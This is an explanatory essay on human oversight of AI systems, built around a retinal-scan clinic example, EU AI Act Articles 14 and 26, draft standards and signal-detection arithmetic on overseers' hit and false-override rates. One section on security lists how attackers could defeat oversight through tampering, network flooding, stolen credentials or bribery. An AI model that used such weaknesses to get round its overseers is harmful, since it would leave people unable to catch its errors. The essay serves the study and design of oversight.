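# Human oversight of AI systems: equipping people to understand and intervene, and keeping oversight secure

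## What human oversight of AI is for, and what it depends on

Human oversight of AI is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. For example, a doctor may check the findings of diagnostic software, a hiring manager may check automated ratings of applicants, and an air traffic controller may reject a computed flight path. Oversight is needed because testing before release does not find every fault. A model that did well on one hospital's images may do worse on another's, its accuracy may decline as equipment and patients change, and someone may feed it manipulated data. Its outputs may also treat one group of people unfairly even when its average accuracy is high. Technical safeguards catch some of these problems, and human oversight is meant to deal with the rest. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight for systems that the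 Act classes as high-risk.

Researchers used the term "human oversight" for years without agreeing on what it covered. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. The paper treats oversight as a deliberate activity, in which an organisation appoints people, trains them and gives them a place in its procedures. A colleague who happens to notice an error does not count. The work is often divided, with one person checking single outputs, another looking at borderline cases, and developers following the system's behaviour over months. Oversight consists of monitoring and intervention, and it is effective if harm becomes rarer or milder.

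The test is hard to meet because a hospital has to show that patients came to less harm than they would have without the doctor, not just that she signed every report. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, because the person has to notice a wrong output while the system appears to be working. The most demanding level is synergy, where the person and the AI system together do better than either would alone.

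*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly, as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what it does or what follows from it. This definition excludes performance monitoring and engineering decisions, even when the same person does them. The wider definition seems better for practical purposes, because some faults do not show in any single case. A doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that an AI system misses disease more often in one group of patients, but someone who compares results across thousands of scans can.

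### A system for reading retinal scans

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical case that includes most of what an overseer has to deal with. An optical coherence tomography scanner uses light to image the layers of a patient's retina. An AI system analyses the images, distinguishes between diseases such as diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, and suggests a diagnosis and a treatment. A doctor receives this output together with the images. The oversight tools on her workstation let her choose slices of the scan, highlight the regions that weighed heavily in the AI system's result, and add statistics. A chief physician or medical director supervises her medical work, and a business director runs the clinic. An outside body issues guidelines on diagnosis and treatment, some of them binding. The doctor also talks to the patient,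 which Ditz and colleagues count as an important signal for oversight, while the AI system receives only the images of his eyes.

Suppose that the clinic makes 10,000 scans a year and the AI output is wrong on 4% of them. The doctor catches 75% of the errors (her hit rate) and wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs (her false override rate). Assuming that her corrections are right, she fixes 300 of the 400 errors and misses 100. She also introduces 192 new errors among the 9,600 correct outputs, which leaves 292 wrong results. Her oversight reduces the number of errors by about a quarter, and about two thirds of those that remain are ones she introduced. A false override rate of just over 3% would cancel the benefit. This count treats all errors as equal, but a missed case of a blinding disease does more harm than an unneeded follow-up appointment. Whether the arrangement amounts to synergy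 depends on how many scans the doctor would misread without the AI output, which the clinic would have to measure separately.

### Overseeing, using and training

In this clinic, the doctor both uses the AI system and oversees it. Elsewhere, different people hold the two roles. Ditz and colleagues give the example of a patient who uses a chatbot for mental-health support while an overseer watches the exchange for signs of danger.

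When one person holds both roles, it is harder to tell when she is overseeing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call her "in the loop" if no decision could be made without her, which makes her a gate. If the decision would be made anyway but she could stop or change it, she is "on the loop", and this is where human oversight belongs. A compulsory signature is a gate, however carefully the doctor gives it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the distinction and adds that a gate people pass as a matter of routine supplies no oversight.

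Baum and Laux acknowledge that the answer depends on which process one has in mind. The doctor's role is corrective for the AI output, which appears on the screen whether or not she acts, but she is a gate for the diagnosis, which cannot reach the patient without her. An auditor should distinguish these roles, because 10,000 signatures show that 10,000 reports passed a gate, but not how often the doctor compared the output with the scan and was ready to reject it.

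The phrase "human in the loop" causes further confusion because it has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where a person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training. An ophthalmologist who labels old scans for a developer is in the loop in the machine-learning sense. Her work may improve next year's model, but it is not oversight because it does not protect patients whom the current model is about to misdiagnose. The case would be different if the developer retrained the model because its errors in the clinic were harming patients, which Gaube and colleagues count as an intervention.

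*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also describes a newer blurring of the roles of user and overseer. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, put ordinary users in an overseer's position by asking for their approval along the way. Under Gaube and colleagues' definition, being asked for approval would not make these users overseers unless someone had also assigned them to oversight and prepared them for it.

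### One scan, from monitoring to intervention

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding, and intervening. Suppose a man with diabetes tells his doctor that straight lines have begun to look bent, but the AI output for his scan shows no disease.

The doctor monitors by comparing the AI output with the patient's complaint, his earlier scans and the new images. She calls up further slices and finds fluid under the retina, in a region that the oversight tools did not highlight. She then assesses the risk by judging how likely the AI output is to be wrong and how serious each possible mistake would be. The patient could lose part of his sight if the disease went untreated, while a needless referral would take up an afternoon. She could accept the output, repeat the scan, ask a colleague or override. She decides to override, and intervenes by changing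 the diagnosis in the report, referring the patient for treatment and reporting the discrepancy.

If she had found nothing wrong, leaving the output alone would also have been a decision. Baum and Laux point out that such watchful non-intervention does not change the output, but is still much of what effective oversight consists of, because she would have stopped a defective one.

Her report starts the loop again at another level. A clinical safety officer who receives four such reports in a month may see a pattern that no single doctor could. The medical director may then suspend the AI system for that disease and inform the vendor. After a suspension, the clinic also has to monitor whether its doctors keep up with 40 scans a day on their own.

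### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs to do that reliably. They identify four conditions: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

Epistemic access is knowing enough about the system and the situation to see when and how to act. It does not require complete knowledge. A doctor may know enough to protect the patient without knowing how the model works inside. But suppose a doctor is rested, conscientious and able to change any report, and her workstation shows only the AI system's verdict and one selected slice of the scan. If the system misses fluid that lies in a different slice, she lacks the epistemic access she needs to correct the error.

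A doctor may also see the fluid, press the override button and achieve nothing, because the clinic's software files her correction as a comment and sends the original diagnosis to the referral office. She lacks causal power because no action available to her would avert the harm. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective options "pseudo-options" and give a broken stop button as one example. An unattractive option can still provide causal power, so someone who can halt a production line has it even if halting the line is very expensive.

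Self-control, the ability to decide and act for oneself, is the hardest condition to isolate. Exhaustion can remove it, but a doctor who is falling asleep also stops noticing things and so loses epistemic access, an overlap that Sterz and colleagues concede. Coercion, which Ditz and colleagues include, is a clearer example. A doctor may know that the output is wrong, have a working override and want to help the patient, but lack self-control because a man who has threatened her family tells her to sign. The condition also covers attention. On Sterz and colleagues' account, oversight of a fleet of autonomous vehicles is ineffective if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, even though the fault lies in the job.

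Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions: wanting to reduce the risks that the oversight exists to reduce, while giving due weight to other people's interests. A doctor whose pay depends on the number of reports she finishes may see the fluid, know what it means, have a working override, and still let the output stand because a correction takes ten minutes. Malice is worse, because knowledge and power over the system make a malicious overseer more dangerous. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides its high rankings of people of colour.

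### Are the conditions necessary and sufficient?

Sterz and colleagues claim that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They add that the first three together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

In the clinic cases, losing any one condition let the wrong diagnosis through, which supports the claim that each is necessary. One possible counterexample is an overseer who overrides outputs at random. She will sometimes correct an error, but nobody could rely on her. Another is an indifferent doctor who corrects errors only because she fears a penalty. Her case suggests that the intention to reduce the risk is enough, whatever the motive. Reflexes are harder to classify. A person who slams a stop button milliseconds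 before a robot injures a worker has averted harm, but it is debatable whether he decided anything. Sterz and colleagues regard the act as a real decision, and offer a looser definition of self-control to readers who disagree.

Sufficiency is the weaker half of the claim. The doctor with a 75% hit rate may have good images, a working override, a clear head and good intentions, and she still misses 100 errors a year. One can reply that her epistemic access was not sufficient for those 100 scans. But that reply is always available, because Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as *sufficient* knowledge and causal power as the ability to establish a *sufficient* causal connection. They say that the vagueness is intentional, that effectiveness comes in degrees, and that "effective" means effective enough for the context, but they don't specify how much is enough. So the claim holds, but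 it is close to being true by definition. A clinic can use the four conditions to find out why its oversight failed. To decide whether 100 missed errors are too many, it needs the test of Gaube and colleagues and a count of harm with and without the doctor's review.

A clinic also cannot assume that the conditions vary independently. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are self-reports rather than tests of knowledge, and a drone experiment differs considerably from clinical work. Still, the result fits the worry that an overseer whose overrides have no effect will eventually stop paying attention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which restates the four conditions, stresses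 that overseers need sustained motivation and engagement, and treats this as a matter of how an employer designs the job.

The claim also concerns a single overseer, while most oversight involves several people. Suppose that a technician sees the error rate climb after a software update but has no authority to suspend the AI system. The medical director has that authority but only hears of the problem at a monthly meeting. By then the clinic has made some 800 scans with the faulty system. Both people are alert and mean well, and between them they meet all four conditions. But a team can divide the conditions among its members only if knowledge reaches the person with the power to act in time for action to help. Sterz and colleagues allow that several people may each be responsible for the same risk. Their definition does not cover the responsibility of a group as such, though they think it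 could be adapted to do so. Adding people can also make oversight worse. Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

### Why security belongs to the subject

Fatigue, bad software and badly designed jobs can each destroy a condition that oversight depends on by accident, and an outsider can do so on purpose. Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, examine this danger with a threat model, a structured list of what needs protection, what could harm it and how to prevent that harm. An attacker can take away the doctor's epistemic access by tampering with the AI system so that it no longer behaves as she expects. Flooding the clinic's network with traffic can block her interventions, which removes her causal power. Threats attack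 her self-control, and Ditz and colleagues say the same of a stolen password that lets somebody else act in her name. A bribe replaces her intentions. Deliberate attacks may also be harder to notice than ordinary failures, because an attacker can choose which patient to target, while a tired doctor misses errors more or less at random. One wrong diagnosis among 10,000 scans will not show in the clinic's yearly figures.

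## Deciding what is overseen, by whom and when

An organisation should list the risks before it looks for overseers, because no single person can see every kind of fault. For the retinal scans, the list might include missed disease, treatment for the wrong disease, needless referrals, worse results for one group of patients, a loss of accuracy after a software update, and use on kinds of patients for whom the vendor never tested the system.

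Gaube and colleagues offer a template for this work and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The template has a second list for risks that arise from the oversight itself. In their hiring case, an AI system scores applicants on recorded interviews, and bad scores may go unnoticed because there are many applicants and little time to check them. In air traffic control, the second list includes heavy workload and unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors.

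The next step is to choose a level of oversight for each risk. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight tracks the system's behaviour over days or weeks and leads to changes in the model, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to demand that the model be retrained.

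The right level of oversight depends partly on where evidence of a problem would first appear and how soon harm would follow. Fluid under one patient's retina shows in his scan, and his treatment cannot wait for a quarterly review, so this risk needs real-time oversight. A higher error rate among older patients shows only when many cases are reviewed together. Some risks need oversight at more than one level. In the hiring case, a technician who sees a benchmark go out of bounds can stop the scoring module, but he also warns the hiring manager, who may be looking at a faulty score at that moment.

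Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several AI agents interact, because the agents' joint behaviour is hard to interpret. Such systems may need built-in limits before deployment.

### The template filled in for the eye clinic

The template first describes the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. In this example, a doctor reads 40 scans a day with the help of the AI system's suggestions. The template then describes the oversight at each level. The staffing and intervals in this version are illustrative.

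| | Real time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Wrong diagnosis or treatment for one patient | Falling accuracy; worse results for one group | Use outside the vendor's instructions; unreported incidents |
| Overseer | Doctor who reads the scan | Clinical safety officer | Compliance officer |
| Tools | Scan slices, highlighted regions, statistics | Record of overrides; error rates by patient group and scanner | Vendor's instructions, incident reports, training records |
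| Monitoring | Every scan | Weekly, and after each software update | Quarterly, and after each serious report |
| Risk assessment | How likely is an error, and what would it cost this patient? | Is the change larger than chance, and whom does it affect? | Does the problem breach a legal or contractual duty? |
| Decision | Override if the images or the patient's complaint contradict the output; if in doubt, ask a colleague | Suspend first if patients may be at risk, then investigate | Follow the clinic's reporting rules |
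| Intervention | Change the report, refer the patient, report the discrepancy | Warn the doctors; suspend the AI system for the affected disease | Notify vendor and authorities; stop use until the vendor fixes the fault |

In this version, the safety officer can suspend the AI system herself and tell the medical director afterwards, so she doesn't have to wait for a monthly meeting to act on a rising error rate.

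Filling in the table also shows how much of the doctor's time oversight takes. If checking one output takes three minutes, checking 40 scans a day takes two hours. The doctor also overrides about 490 outputs a year, or two a day, which adds another 20 minutes at ten minutes each. If the roster has no room for these two hours and 20 minutes, the clinic has assigned oversight without giving the doctor time to do it.

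Each level of oversight requires different competence. The doctor has to know retinal disease and the conditions under which the AI system tends to fail, while the safety officer needs enough statistics to tell a trend from chance variation. Gaube and colleagues found that completing the template thoroughly requires people who do the work, people who know the technology and people who know AI governance and ethics. They do not expect every organisation to complete every field. A vendor might focus on real-time oversight, while someone who writes hospital policy might focus on compliance.

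### What Article 14 requires of the system

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mainly covers what the provider has to build. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to be designed, including with suitable interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. This applies in particular to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, so oversight supplements a sound system.

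Paragraph 3 ties the measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The vendor of the retinal system might build an override button and tell clinics to have a second doctor read any poor-quality scan.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

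- (a) understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of the available tools;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
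- (e) intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For the doctor, point (c) includes knowing whether "80%" on her screen means that 80 of 100 such patients have the disease or is only an internal score. Point (d) covers ignoring a suggestion, replacing it, and withdrawing a referral that the software has already sent. The first three abilities mostly concern epistemic access, and the last two concern causal power. The list covers self-control and fitting intentions much less. For example, the doctor may be aware of automation bias but still have an incentive to rush because her employer pays her by the scan.

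Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the two-person check is disproportionate under EU or national law, although these areas include some of the settings in which a false match would do the most harm.

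### What Article 26 requires of the organisation

A clinic can buy a system with an excellent override but assign oversight to someone who is afraid to use it. Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The 2026 amendments left this sentence unchanged, according to the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that many teams point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. Even if the chart shows who has authority, it doesn't show whether the doctor assigned to oversight has two free hours a day to do it.

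The European Commission's *Article 26*, in the wording that preceded the amendments, lists the other duties. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions, monitor its operation and, where they control the input data, ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A clinic can meet these deadlines only if somebody on duty has the power to suspend the system, which is another reason to give that power to the safety officer.

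Article 26 also requires deployers to keep logs, cooperate with authorities and, if they are employers, tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when a system covered by the Act's Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including remote biometric identification. The retinal system is high-risk as a medical device rather than under Annex III, so this duty would not cover the clinic's patients.

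### When the duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Medical devices are in the second group. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirmed that they remain subject to the high-risk requirements. The trade association had hoped these requirements would be implemented through medical device law alone.

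A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The clinic could buy the retinal system in early 2028 and run it for years without coming under Articles 14 and 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The amending regulation also relaxed the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

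The 2028 date may not be final for medical AI. Under a pending Commission proposal on device law, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Another firm, Taylor Wessing, expects the overlap between the two sets of rules to be settled mainly in that reform. The European Parliament's health committee supports removing the duplication but wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

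### The draft standards

Article 14 does not specify how quickly an overseer must be able to react, or how a provider should show that its interface works. A European standard, prEN 18229-3, is meant to supply such detail but is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the entry from Germany's standards body, DIN, gives 7 August 2026 as the publication date and 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), written in February, can mislead readers because it refers them to part 1 of the standard, while human oversight is now covered separately in part 3.

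*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the British standards body BSI, covers all sectors and primarily addresses organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The full text is for sale, but DIN publishes its table of contents, which gives a fair idea of its demands. It has clauses on identifying risk scenarios, the time available to react, overload, reviewing who is assigned to oversight, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. In the eye clinic, the safety officer's weekly statistics would be retrospective review, and the doctor's response to a warning about a blurred scan would be intervention after an alert.

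Two headings suggest that the draft goes further than the Act. One concerns testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 only mentions awareness of it. The other concerns limits on how much residual risk a provider may leave to the deployer to manage, which could stop a vendor from shipping a weak system with a long list of instructions for the doctor.

The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a draft from November 2025, whose public enquiry ended on 16 February 2026. The entry gives the title and the responsible committee but no requirements, so an organisation cannot plan around it yet. The amended Act also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

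### Expert or monitor, one person or two

Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when they implement the provider's oversight measures. They still have to decide whether to appoint an expert in the task or someone trained to monitor AI systems.

Only an eye specialist can see that the AI system has mistaken one disease for another. A trained monitor who can't read a retina could still notice that a scan is too dark or comes from a type of scanner that the vendor never tested. Similarly, in the hiring case of Gaube and colleagues, a warning tool tracks audio quality and transcription errors, because poor transcripts can lower the scores of applicants whose first language is not English. People can spot a garbled transcript without having to judge the applicant. In the clinic, a monitor can help catch problems with the scans but can't adequately replace the doctor. The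 doctor's advantage may also shrink over time, since Gaube and colleagues warn that working with AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. Regularly reading scans without AI would be one way to preserve that expertise.

The effect of adding a second overseer depends on the rule for combining the two overseers' judgments. Suppose a second doctor has the same 75% hit rate and 2% false override rate as the first, and the two make their mistakes independently.

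| Rule | AI errors left | New errors | Wrong results per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| One doctor | 100 | 192 | 292 |
| Two doctors, either can override | 25 | 380 | 405 |
| Two doctors, both must agree to override | 175 | 4 | 179 |

If either doctor can override the AI system, they catch almost all of its errors but introduce so many of their own that the clinic would have done slightly better without them. If both must agree, the total number of errors falls to 179, and the second doctor only has to look at the two outputs a day that the first wants to change. But 75 more of the AI system's errors survive than with a single doctor. If many of those are missed diseases, the clinic is worse off despite the lower total. The clinic could instead require agreement only when an override would change "disease" to "no disease", and let either doctor make the opposite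 change alone.

The two-person check in Article 14 works similarly. Both people must confirm a match, so either can block it. This makes sense where acting on a false match does more harm than missing a true one.

All of this depends on the two doctors being independent, and real doctors would not be fully independent. They look at the same blurred image and the same AI output, and the first doctor's signature may sway the second. The word "separately" in Article 14 addresses this problem, and the draft standard has a clause on the independence of reviewers. Two overseers may also leave the work to each other, which is a risk in the hiring case too. Having the second doctor record her judgment before she sees the first one's would help with both problems.

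### The doctor who oversees her own tool

The doctor is well placed to oversee the tool in real time because she has the scan and the patient in front of her, but she also has a stake in accepting its output. She can accept it in a moment, while overriding it takes ten minutes. If she reports a pattern of errors, the safety officer may suspend the tool she relies on to get through 40 scans a day. And if she accepted a similar output last week, rejecting this one means admitting that she may have harmed a patient. These pressures bias her judgment toward accepting the output, even if she is honest.

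The same conflict appears in the hiring case, where the manager who checks the AI system's scores must also complete the hiring task quickly. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to be both user and overseer, but warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

An overseer from outside the team has no queue of patients to clear, but she sees the case later and cannot ask the patient whether straight lines look bent. She may know too little about the clinic's routines to understand why an output went wrong. She can also have her own conflict of interest, for example if the vendor pays her.

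It seems best to divide the powers. The doctor keeps the override, because nobody else can act in time for the patient. Someone who is not responsible for the number of scans should check a sample of the outputs the doctor accepted and decide on suspensions. In the eye clinic this would be the safety officer, provided she reports to the medical director, not the business director. The clinic should also count time spent on overrides as part of the doctor's work, so that being careful does not make the doctor look slow.

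### Two objections to relying on overseers

The discussion so far has assumed that the system is worth using, an assumption Ben Green disputes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often cannot do what oversight policies require of them, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Gaube and colleagues cite Green's work to warn that oversight can create an illusion of control.

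The clinic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose the vendor offered a much worse system, with wrong output on 20% of scans. The same doctor would correct 1,500 of the 2,000 errors and introduce 160 new ones, leaving 660 wrong results. Her oversight would remove two thirds of the errors, compared with about a quarter for the better system, but patients would receive more than twice as many wrong results as the 292 they get now. Oversight tends to prevent more harm when the system makes more errors, so a large reduction in errors is not a reason to deploy a system. The clinic has to compare the final number of wrong results with the number it could achieve using another system or none.

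The Act partly answers Green's objection, since it requires oversight in addition to its other measures. But a deployer who wants reassurance can still get it from the doctor's signature.

M. C. Elish objects in *Moral crumple zones* (2019) that after an accident the human operator absorbs the blame and the technological system escapes it, much as part of a car crumples to protect the passengers. If a patient of the clinic goes blind after a missed diagnosis, the doctor's name will be on the report, but the record may not show that she had 90 seconds for the scan or that the vendor's software hid the relevant slice. On Sterz and colleagues' account, such obstacles can relieve her of moral responsibility. A record of the time, training and authority the clinic gave her would therefore protect her as well as the patients, and would make it harder for the clinic to blame her for its own decisions.

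In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux argues that institutions should expect that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, much as democracies put checks on the people who hold office. Separating the override from the power to suspend is a small example of such a check. Such checks are a good answer to the complaint that individual overseers are unreliable, and they ease Elish's worry because responsibility no longer rests on one person. They are a weaker answer to Green, since carefully designed checks can make a bad system look even more respectable. To meet his objection, the clinic would have to decide whether to use the AI system at all before appointing anyone to oversee it, and be willing to reject it.

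## Giving overseers the information and decision support they need

The overseers of a clinic's AI system have to recognise a wrong output when it appears. Gaube and colleagues describe three requirements for this: signs of the error must be available to the overseer, she must notice them, and she must interpret them correctly. A doctor could miss the same disease because the relevant scan slice was not on her screen, because she was too rushed to look at it, or because she mistook fluid for a flaw in the image. These failures need different remedies, so a clinic should find out which one it has before buying new software.

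### Available, noticed and interpreted

A sign is available if the overseer can see it while there is still time to act. For a single scan, the oversight tools can supply every slice, the patient's earlier scans, his complaint and a measure of image quality. They can also show the AI system's confidence and warn the doctor when a scan comes from a type of scanner absent from the training data. The safety officer needs trends, such as the override rate for each scanner and patient group. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when signs are hidden, late or scattered across several systems. An archive that takes two minutes to open is of little use to a doctor who has three minutes for each check. To test for this failure, the clinic can give a missed case to a second expert, first with the original screen and then with the complete record. If he finds the disease only the second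 time, the first doctor lacked information.

Confidence estimates help overseers find errors only if they are lower on the outputs that the system gets wrong. Good calibration, which means that outputs marked "90%" are right 90% of the time, does not guarantee this. The clinic's AI system is right on 96% of scans, so a display that showed "96%" beside every output would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the doctor find a single error. People also find percentages hard to use, according to *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind. The article suggests "low", "medium" and "high" instead.

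Overseers have difficulty noticing warning signs when they have too much to check. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often checked every answer in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the system's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline cases.

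Alerts can direct attention in a similar way. Suppose a warning tool flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones. It would produce 1,280 alerts a year, and one in four would flag an actual error. That is about five alerts a day, few enough for the doctor to study each flagged scan thoroughly. But the tool would miss 80 errors a year, and she might look at those scans less carefully than before. If noticing is the weak point, the doctor will say afterwards that she never saw a sign that was on the screen. Such misses are likely to cluster late in the day or when the queue is long.

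Interpretation fails when the doctor sees the sign but draws the wrong conclusion. Two doctors may disagree about the same fluid, or one may mention it in her notes and still accept the AI's output. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear standards for what counts as a problem, tools that explain why a sign matters, and feedback on past outcomes. Feedback is scarce in an eye clinic because a patient whose disease the doctor missed may come back a year later or go elsewhere. The doctor will not learn of her mistake unless someone traces the case and shows it to her.

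Overseers are also poor judges of whether they have seen enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing AI agents ran tests and looked through the agents' work, but they left out the one check that could have revealed a hidden fault and sometimes misread the results they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. So the clinic would learn little by asking the doctor how sure she is, but it could specify what she has to look at before she accepts a finding of "no disease".

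### Decision support that repeats the error

An explanation usually comes from the same model as the output, so it is not a separate source of evidence. If the model overlooks fluid in one slice of a scan, its explanation will probably highlight regions in other slices. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), found that whenever the language model GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis, the step-by-step reasoning leading up to it was also wrong, so there was no mismatch between the two to warn the doctor.

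A second AI system that checks the first has the same weakness if its developers trained it on the same images. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), which describes a display for overseeing automated research, warns that automated reviewers may reproduce errors similar to those in the work they review. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by language models that checked compliance tasks, and found that elaborate records of how the work was done led some models to reject correct work with confidence, but did not make the models miss errors. In the clinic, a checker that rejected correct work would add to the doctor's false alerts.

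Evidence that has not passed through the model is more useful to the doctor, such as the patient's complaint, last year's scan, or a printed grid on which the patient can show where the lines look bent. Before buying a warning tool, the clinic should ask what model and data it uses, then test it on scans that the AI system is known to have misread. If the tool gives no warning on those scans, its performance on others hardly matters. Even a good tool can fail if an attacker falsifies the data it relies on.

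### Error detection as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing error detection with signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. In oversight, the "signal" is an error in the AI output. The theory separates overseers' sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from their response bias, which is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that simple accuracy figures often mix the two up.

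For the 10,000 scans, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Doctor overrides | Doctor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI output wrong (400) | 300 hits | 100 misses |
| AI output correct (9,600) | 192 wrong overrides | 9,408 correct acceptances |

The top row shows the doctor's hit rate of 75%, and the bottom row shows her false override rate of 2%. Her 100 misses and 192 wrong overrides add up to the 292 wrong results.

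If the doctor's hit rate fell to 40%, she would miss 240 errors and introduce 192, for a total of 432 wrong results, compared with 400 without her review. She breaks even at a hit rate of 48%, when she corrects 192 errors and introduces 192. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

More generally, let *p* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false override rate. Review reduces the number of errors only if

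*h* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*).

When an AI system is wrong on 4% of scans, a doctor's overrides reduce the total number of errors only if her hit rate is more than 24 times her false override rate. When the system is wrong on 1%, her hit rate has to be more than 99 times as high. A doctor who wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs can't achieve that even if she catches every error, because in 10,000 scans she would correct 100 errors and introduce 198. A doctor who improves the results of a mediocre system can therefore worsen those of an excellent one.

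These totals assume that every wrong override creates an error and that every hit ends in the right diagnosis. But a doctor may correctly reject the AI system's diagnosis and then choose another wrong one, which would make her review less useful than the figures suggest. A colleague may also reverse a wrong override before it affects the patient. If colleagues reversed half of the wrong overrides, 196 wrong results would remain and the break-even hit rate would drop to 24%.

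### More suspicion or better evidence

Signal detection theory can also predict what happens if the doctor becomes more or less willing to override while her ability stays the same. In the standard model, sensitivity is *d′* = z(*h*) − z(*f*), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For the doctor's 75% and 2%, this is 0.67 + 2.05, or about 2.7. Keeping that value fixed gives these approximate results:

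| When she overrides | Hit rate | False override rate | Missed AI errors | Wrong overrides | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 60% | 0.7% | 160 | 64 | 224 |
| As now | 75% | 2% | 100 | 192 | 292 |
| On slight suspicion | 90% | 7.4% | 40 | 710 | 750 |

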